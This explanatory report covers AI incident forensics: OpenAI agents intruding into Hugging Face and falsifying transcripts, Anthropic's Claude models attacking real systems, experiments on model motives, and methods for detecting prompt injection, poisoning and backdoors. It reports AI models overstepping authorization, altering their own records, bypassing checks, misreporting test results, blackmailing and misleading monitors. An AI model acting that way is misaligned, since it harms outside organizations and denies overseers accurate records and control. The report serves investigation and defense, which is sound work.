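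Wijk and colleagues also could not test the main model in changed situations, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They therefore had to infer motives from what the agents had written at the time.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

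GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Hugging Face avoided this problem because it had, for practical reasons, used an unrelated model to read its log. Checking GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions with a second copy of the same model would add little, just as a second reading from the same PLC adds little to the first.

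OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, the investigators received a set that they estimate captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have missed most of the evidence.

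### Falsified records

The team discovered only on that third visit that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated.

The cases of falsification that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognize. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were preparing to deceive the automated grader, not people. A more ambitious falsification might have left nothing to find, but the investigators thought that they would then have seen some cases of intermediate size. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches by the same software that had failed to notice the falsification earlier.

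OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those transcripts differed from the logs that OpenAI meant. Wijk's team had not seen OpenAI's report before both reports were published, so the team's report does not address the discrepancy.

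The OpenAI agents had altered the records of their own actions, whereas investigators at Natanz would have had to distrust their screens because an outsider had altered the PLCs. An agent's transcript is still useful evidence of what it did, but investigators need to compare it with something the agent could not change.

The agents' written reasoning provided one such check, because the agents showed little sign of trying to alter it and often described their tampering openly. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. Future models may be more careful about what they write if they learn that investigators read it.

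The team could also compare records kept in different places. It could match messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and Hugging Face had its own log of what reached its servers. But the copy of the message board dated from July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they could not rule it out.

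Gaps in the transcripts were also hard to interpret. Some transcripts were missing short stretches because the agents' virtual computers had reset, and others seemed to end too soon. Some agents had aimed to erase parts of their own records, apparently without success. An investigator who finds a gap therefore has to consider whether a system fault caused it or an agent deleted the data.

Likewise, if an AI at a waterworks doubled the chlorine dose, investigators would need to compare its log with a flow meter record that the AI could not alter.

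### Intrusion and misalignment at once

The incident was an intrusion for Hugging Face and misalignment for OpenAI. The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to revoke credentials and rebuild servers regardless of why the agents had entered. OpenAI faced misalignment because its own models had knowingly gone beyond what it wanted. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, which Hugging Face could not have done.

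OpenAI had also suffered an intrusion. The July 19 alert concerned its own network, where agents went on to gain administrator access to a group of research machines. Its security staff had to remove unauthorized accounts and rebuild systems, much as they would have after a break-in by an outsider.

The example of the doubled chlorine dose listed misalignment and intrusion as separate possible causes. The Hugging Face incident shows that investigators should not treat evidence for one as evidence against the other. The odds rule still applies, but each cause needs its own odds. Hugging Face's log made an intrusion almost certain but gave little evidence about whether the agents were obeying their owner.

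Human error also contributed. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The missing safeguards also mattered. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software setup it uses for customers, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. The behavior therefore depended heavily on the situation, but the models had also learned some of it in training, where OpenAI found that similar cheating had earned rewards.

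Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the event an "accidental cyberattack." Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wrote this on July 25, when he already knew whose agents they were. "Accidental" describes OpenAI's role, since it had not intended an attack, but not the conduct of the agents that recognized they had no authorization and continued.

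This distinction may be hard to apply in law. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security specialist Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and that the law on hacking by AI is unclear. The agents' reasoning is good evidence that they knew what they were doing, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew.

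## Anthropic's revised diagnosis and the experiments in model forensics

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic called the cases closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the real internet while the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and changed its diagnosis to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness.

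Anthropic revised its diagnosis mainly because it used new methods. It decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, so it put its models back into the same situations, changed a detail and checked whether they acted differently. The outside investigators at OpenAI had been unable to do this.

### Four break-ins

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. One outside company had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access but did not list the systems it could attack.

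| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's systems after its practice target shut down | Part of a simulated internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
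| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organization's system and collected credentials after failing to quit the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic missed the fourth case in July because its AI-assisted search overlooked some relevant transcripts. It found the case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

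Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the misconfiguration explains only how Claude could reach those systems, not why it attacked them after seeing signs that they were real.

### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

Mythos 5 planned to reach its target through PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, which led it to look for a phone number and cryptocurrency to pay for one. At one point it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then it decided, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated.

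Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognize a real system. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, so the model could recognize real systems. This does not prove that it had done so during the incident, when it clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

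Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in almost 90% of its answers that they might. Within about 200 actions that share dropped to around 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package. Over the same period the model saw more signs that it was on the real internet, which should have made it more likely to acknowledge real effects.

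Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

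The reruns tested the July explanation more directly. Anthropic cut off the transcript shortly before an important decision, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue while another Claude model imitated the replies of outside systems. Anthropic repeated this many times for each edit because the model's outputs vary from run to run.

Extra evidence that the network was real, added when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

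Clearer information did change Mythos 5's behavior, however. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects the model kept going partly because it was already doing so.

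Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated when taking 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tools produced text indicating that the environment was real. The tools sometimes produce made-up explanations, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

Part of the bias may have a more innocent explanation, which Anthropic itself raises. Many of Claude's training exercises are simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one would usually have been right. The same habit would lead to honest mistakes on the real internet. This could explain why Mythos 5 misread the evidence, but not why it went ahead just as often after writing that the target might be real.

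### Different causes in the other incidents

Because Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was a real website with real users, Anthropic expected more evidence of this to make no difference. It tested whether evidence about permission would make a difference.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
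| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data, so the relevant belief was that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. Its error was closer to a mistake than Mythos 5's, but it was careless, because the model almost never considered who had granted the authorization.

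The internal research model investigated whether its internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, while the original had judged only 31% to be real. The original model later recognized a real company and stopped, but this is weak evidence of good judgment, because when Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

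How reassuring that figure is depends on whether successive decisions are independent. If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200. If the same tendency determined every decision, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The design of the exercises also contributed. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented it. Anthropic has examined that incident in less depth and is less concerned about it.

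Anthropic also ran newer models from the moments just before the harmful steps. The table gives the approximate share of reruns in which each model did not take the next step:

| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Opus 5 was the safest of the three models in one situation and no better than the original in another, so a rerun from a single point is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. These tests also covered only one turn and made the newer models continue from another model's actions, which they might never have taken themselves.

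Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it used AI models to classify most of the answers and actions. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could check the analysis. By September it had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

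### Why the action does not settle the motive

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a particular action. Its main task is to separate mistakes from misalignment, which means finding out whether the model knew it was going against what its developer or user wanted.

Aditya and Gerson, two researchers who work on these methods, give the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into the software that monitors it. This looks like an attempt to escape oversight, but the agent may simply have been confused or made an error. As Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, point out, many motives can often lead to the same action. The right response depends on which it was. If the agent was confused, requiring a person to approve risky changes would probably be enough. An agent that meant to disable its monitor would look for a way around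 the approval as well. (Even then, investigators would have to consider whether somebody had planted the behavior.)

Mythos 5's behavior is hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, which suggests a mistake. But its errors consistently favored continuing the task, and it could recognize the evidence when it had no task to finish. Anthropic calls this misalignment, but whether it meets the stricter definition, which requires knowledge, is unresolved.

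Another investigation found the same pattern. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model often attacked in recreated versions of the incident, even though, when questioned separately, it said such an attack would be harmful.

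### A two-step protocol

The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* proposes a general procedure for such cases. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, to form hypotheses about its motive. They then test what each hypothesis predicts, mainly by changing the model's instructions or surroundings.

No one can check a conclusion about a model's motives against a known answer, so the researchers look for several experiments that support the same conclusion but have different weaknesses. They practiced on six artificial environments in which models did something worrying for unclear reasons.

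In one experiment, a user asks Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to make a small improvement to a software library. The model has to install an automatic check for type errors, which are places where the code uses the wrong kind of data, then add a small marker file and commit it (save it to the project's official history). The library already contains many type errors, so the new check blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

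Kimi's chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes included arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's. Either could have been the real reason for its behavior, an excuse, or neither.

The rate at which Kimi took the shortcut fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. The same result would fit if Kimi thought such a large repair went beyond a small request. But in that case it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation as an outsider, and it never did. Together, the two results make laziness a better explanation than a misunderstanding.

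The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew, while taking the shortcut, that it was acting against the user's wishes. They reasoned that a model that knew this might try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow option would leave out the shortcut, and a broad one would reveal it. Kimi did not choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after doing the work properly.

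They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that Kimi believed it was defying the user. They were cautious because Kimi might have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover them up. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that knew it was cheating would attempt a cover-up in such a test 40% of the time, and one that did not know never would. Finding no cover-up then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which by the odds rule lowers a 50% chance of misalignment only to 37.5%.

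### Alarming behavior with ordinary explanations

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that seemingly concerning behavior is often compatible with benign explanations. It adds that researchers usually find such behavior by searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use is hard to know.

In the best-known example, several models in simulated workplaces blackmailed people when faced with deletion, which looks like an instinct for self-preservation. Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction that told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. Separately, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on whether they blackmailed anyone.

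These results weaken the case that a drive to survive caused the blackmail. But a model that resorts to blackmail because of one suggestive sentence is still dangerous, and the sentence does not explain the remaining 18%. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests, but researchers still find harmful behavior in other simulated workplaces.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied a cleaner case, in which models solving math problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Those instructions conflicted with the instruction to finish the problems, and it was unclear which took priority. When the researchers stated that the shutdown did, the behavior disappeared. This suggests that the models were not acting to preserve themselves, since a model determined to survive would have had no reason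 to comply.

In a third case, Anthropic planted defamatory articles about itself in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model invented results of its own. Closer examination suggested that it mistook the articles for a prompt injection and ignored them, as it had been trained to do with hostile text, rather than trying to protect Anthropic's reputation. The suspicion was misplaced here, but it would be useful in an AI that reads maintenance notes at a power plant.

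### How much a model's own account is worth

A model's explanation can leave out the real cause even when it contains nothing false. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files showed that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model added a warning for the investors, giving ethical, legal and financial reasons, often several at once.

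The researchers then removed possible reasons from the files. Taking out the ethically troubling material lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. They had to remove several factors together to bring the rate down to about 3%. Some changes had a visible effect only after stronger ones were in place, so an investigator who tested each factor alone could have wrongly ruled some out.

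The model's disclosure rate also depended on the recipient. It disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% when writing to a reporter, and 11% when writing to landlords. Purely ethical concern should have produced more even rates, so who had money at stake seems to have influenced whether the model disclosed the problem.

Asking a model what it would do is also unreliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares models' answers to written dilemmas with their behavior in programming tasks where one of the tests contradicts the specification. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 programming runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice in the dilemmas and cheated in all 120 programming runs.

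Kimi clearly explained the conflict to the operator in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and asked for a correction to the test. Gemini never explained it, and in one task reported only that all tests had passed. An operator could have caught most of Kimi's shortcuts by reading its reports, but would have had to inspect the code Gemini wrote to catch Gemini's.

A misleading account can cause AI monitors, as well as people, to miss misbehavior. Anthropic uses an AI monitor to check transcripts after the fact for sabotage or extreme recklessness. On the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. This is a reason to give an AI in a control room at least one check that doesn't use the AI's explanation.

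### Objections to model forensics

The two-step protocol depends on readable reasoning, since investigators would otherwise have to guess which hypotheses to test. When DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed on a math test, its reasoning helped show that it had often interpreted a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to do badly. The main results held for OpenAI's o3, but the researchers were less confident about that model because they could not see its full chain of thought. If future models reason in a form that people cannot read, investigators will need another source of hypotheses. Tools that read a model's internal activity might become one, but those that Anthropic used are not yet reliable enough to replace readable reasoning.

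Many incidents are also hard to replay. Investigators need at least the same version of the model, the complete transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. The transcript and files must be genuine, and not every transcript at OpenAI was. Outside systems will have changed since the incident, so another model may have to imitate their replies, as in Anthropic's reruns. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites research describing the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Reruns can show how often a model would act in a certain way, but not what decided its action in the original incident. A waterworks that had saved its AI's inputs, and not only its commands, could estimate how often the AI would double the chlorine dose in those conditions.

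Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran each model 150 times in the one based on the capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting real-world behavior from these rates.

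UK AISI nevertheless recommends treating bad behavior in such tests as important evidence of misalignment, partly because some models say they are in a simulation when they are not. Mythos 5 had done this on the real internet. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behavior accordingly. In their fundraising experiment, runs in which Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test had almost the same results as the others, so noticing the artificial setting seems to have made little difference there.

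Some critics doubt that models have motives at all. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* pointed to an experiment in which the first few paragraphs of a model's reasoning largely determined whether it cheated. The model cheated in about 80% of runs that began one way and almost none that began another way. The commenter argued that different contexts activate different patterns of behavior, with no stable motive behind them. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many studies attributing human-like misalignment to models need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

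Researchers in model forensics accept part of this criticism. One part of a model may produce an action that another part represents as wrong, which leaves it unclear what the model as a whole "knew." They call any simple factor a "motive" if it helps predict what a model will do in many situations. Kimi's laziness counts because they could use it to predict that the shortcuts would become rarer as the work became lighter. There may be no clear answer to whether Mythos 5 "really" believed it was in a simulation, but the reruns showed that hints of a real target did not stop it, while telling it plainly that the target was real usually did.

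## Tests for tampered models and hostile instructions

Anthropic wanted to know whether its models had acted by mistake or out of misalignment. It had little reason to suspect an outsider, but a utility would have to consider that possibility. If the AI at a waterworks appeared to double the chlorine dose, an outsider might have compromised the AI or used its password to change the dose directly.

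*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, proposes one category for attacks on AI and another for harm from an AI's misuse or malfunction. To classify an incident correctly, investigators need to know whether an outsider compromised the AI, and they often cannot learn that from the model alone.

### Where the evidence would be

| Route | Evidence that could reveal it | Who usually holds it |
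|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | The readings the AI received and an independent measurement | Operator |
| Prompt injection | Everything the AI read before it acted | Operator, or the supplier whose software passed the text to the model |
| Poisoned training data | The data, its origin and a record of who could change it | Model developer, or whoever trained the model further |
| Altered or swapped model | The model file in use and a trusted record of the correct one | Operator if the model runs on site, otherwise the developer or supplier |
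| Stolen credentials | The model's record of its outputs and the plant's record of commands | Operator, and the developer or supplier if the model runs on their computers |

Stolen credentials are probably the easiest of these to recognize. If the plant received a command from the AI's account but the model never produced it, somebody else probably sent it, as Boden sent messages under the pumping stations' numbers at Maroochy. This test works only if the model's log is complete, because a command missing from the log would look the same as one the model never produced.

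To test for false sensor data, investigators can use reruns like Anthropic's, giving a copy of the AI first the readings it received that night and then the correct ones. If the copy doubles the dose only with the false readings, those readings explain the AI's action. But a broken sensor could have produced the same readings, so investigators still have to find out where the values went wrong. Some attacks also leave no trace in the measurements.

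They can test a suspected prompt injection the same way. Suppose the AI doubles the dose in 60 of 100 reruns with a suspicious maintenance note and in 2 of 100 without it. The note then very likely contributed. Finding the note alone would be weaker evidence, just as finding the BlackEnergy malware was in Ukraine, because many organizations there had the malware but no outage.

The model's internal activity can provide further evidence. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that hostile text in a document consistently drew more of a model's attention when it succeeded in steering the model. Attention measures how strongly each part of the input influences the output. Software could also recognize the hostile text from the model's internal activity. Investigators can repeat the attention measurement only if they have the exact text and access to the model's internals.

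Even a note that changed the AI's behavior may not have been hostile. A technician might leave a note asking a colleague to raise the dose the next day, and the AI might read it and act on it at once. The reruns would give the same results as in an attack, so investigators would have to find out who wrote the note and for whom.

The operator has much less evidence about how the model was made. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research program, points out that many organizations get their models from others and can see little or none of the training data. Many researchers therefore look for hidden behavior in the finished model.

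### Auditing models with planted behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI auditor could find such behavior. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, cheating on programming tests, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

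The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts that let the model continue a text | 58.0% |
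| Automated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts. Without the second AI, the same techniques were no better than chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

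Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped with some models. For example, in the versions that were easiest to audit, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits by chat, in 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable concepts, and in 14 with one that describes that activity in words. But on models with the stronger training against confession, such tools made the auditor slightly worse on average.

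The researchers' training method affected the results as much as the tool did. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An investigator who does not know how someone planted a behavior therefore cannot know which of these rates applies.

Some tools also gave false leads. Models that the researchers pushed toward honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the auditor spent time following up. After an incident, such a confession could lead investigators to blame the model for something an outsider did.

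Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes another in which the auditing team correctly classified only one of five models.

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. The researchers also warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. However, an investigator at a waterworks would already know what the AI had done and could start from there.

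### Detecting adversarial fine-tuning

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) did include clean models. It studa fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Several AI companies offer this as a service, and a customer can misuse it to remove a model's safeguards or plant a backdoor.

The researchers used eight published attacks and five benign sets of training data. The attacks were hard to spot because each training example looked harmless by itself. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 audited every fine-tuned model 20 times with each combination of tools and scored its risk from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of attacks the agent detected at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of the benign audits.

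| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The training data, questions and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Without the training data, the auditor's best detection rate was 19.4%. Many of the fine-tuned models behaved well unless someone questioned them in a particular way. The auditor could often work out how to question them from the training data, then adapt the safety test and observe the harmful behavior directly. An auditor that could only question the model detected 1.4%, barely more than its false alarm rate, and a utility with the same access would be in the same position.

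When the auditor had all its tools, a positive result was about 56 times as likely for an attack as for a benign model. If 1 in 100 fine-tuned models were malicious, a flagged model would have a 36% chance of being malicious by the odds rule. A negative result is less informative because the auditor missed 43.8% of the attacks. It would lower a 50% estimated chance of an attack only to about 31%.

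The ratio of 56 is uncertain because there were only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor detected 60.1% of the attacks, which would lower the ratio to 12 and the 36% to about 11%.

Using only the training data and questions, a single auditor detected 5.6% of the attacks without a false alarm. A second agent that reviewed ten audits and could investigate further with the same tools detected 49.4%. Egler and colleagues still conclude that attackers could often evade their detector.

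### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find by questioning the model because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. TrojAI, a US program, spent several years on this problem. Reese and colleagues, who describe the program, warn that a backdoor in an AI involved in energy production could cause catastrophic outages.

The program settled on two approaches. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. This method was fast but worked less well on large models. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger, which took more computing power and was arguably more successful. In one round with language models, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. Their results varied widely on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst detector's accuracy was close to that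 of guessing.

Newer scanners can detect a backdoor without being given its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that searches a model for traces of the data used to plant a backdoor, then checks whether suspicious phrases have an unusual effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, this scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

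Microsoft's scanner requires the model files, so an operator cannot use it on a model that runs only on the developer's servers. It is also less reliable when a backdoor produces varied responses. This could matter for an AI that controls a plant, which might issue many different commands.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the second model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. The researchers then give both models thousands of other prompts and look for topics on which their internal activity differs. Topics close to the trigger usually ranked well above chance, even though whoever wrote the prompts did not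 know the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small language models, without running the models. The method failed on all 16 backdoors designed to defeat it. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew their own method, and that attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tested only one such strategy, and a determined attacker could try others.

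Investigators have an advantage if the incident already points to a suspected trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that, in models with a known trigger, internal activity almost perfectly separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts. The triggers in this study only made the models switch from English to French or German, and some of the internal patterns that responded to a trigger did not control the switch. Investigators who find a pattern that responds to the suspected trigger would therefore also have to suppress the pattern and check whether the AI's action disappears before concluding that the pattern caused it.

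### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not completely solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering almost any input.

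In simplified form, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies:

**P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) ≈ 0**

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Such a test may flag clean and backdoored models at slightly different rates, but the difference must be too small to be useful. If the test flags 1% of clean models, it also flags about 1% of backdoored ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so neither a positive nor a negative result changes the odds of tampering much.

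Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this result:

- If investigators can only question the model, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. No efficient method could find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently forge a digital signature.
- For certain simple learning methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even if investigators have all the weights and the training data. This proof assumes that particular mathematical problems, some of which also underlie modern encryption, have no efficient solution.

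Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the stronger version to a class of networks with many layers. In their result, even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the models. Its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most:

**ε = Õ(√(m/n))**

Here n is the number of values that enter the network's first layer, and m is the smaller number that leave it. Õ means the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. Without them, the limit is about one percentage point for a layer that reduces a million values to 100.

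This backdoor lets its owner make two quite different inputs produce almost the same output. In a plant, a model that checks for danger could in principle treat dangerous readings as normal. The proof that others cannot do the same without the key again relies on cryptographic assumptions.

It also applies only to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Large language models are not normally built this way. Other researchers have extended the 2022 result to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is far from practical and that even the clean models would have to contain deliberately unreadable programs.

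The proofs rule out a general test that would certify any model as clean, but they don't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in an AI now in use, or could easily do so. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an attacker would gain little by planting one of the 2022 backdoors, because an outsider could cause at least as much trouble without the key.

### Signed models and preserved inputs

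A clean test cannot rule out tampering, so investigators also need to know where the model came from and what has happened to it since. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers keep cryptographically signed records of each saved version of a model, along with its training data sources, settings and test results. The signature covers a short fingerprint of the model file, and altering even one weight changes that fingerprint. An operator can compute the fingerprint of the model in use and compare it with the signed one.

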